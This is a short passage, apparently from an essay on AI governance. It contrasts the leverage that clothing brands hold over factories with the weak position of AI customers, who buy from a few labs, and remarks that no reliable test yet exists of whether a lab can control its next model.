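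The brands had a lot of power because each factory depended on a few large buyers who could easily go elsewhere. AI customers are in nearly the opposite position, because thousands of them buy from a handful of labs. There is also no test yet of whether a lab can control its next model that is as reliable as the tests engineers use on fire doors.
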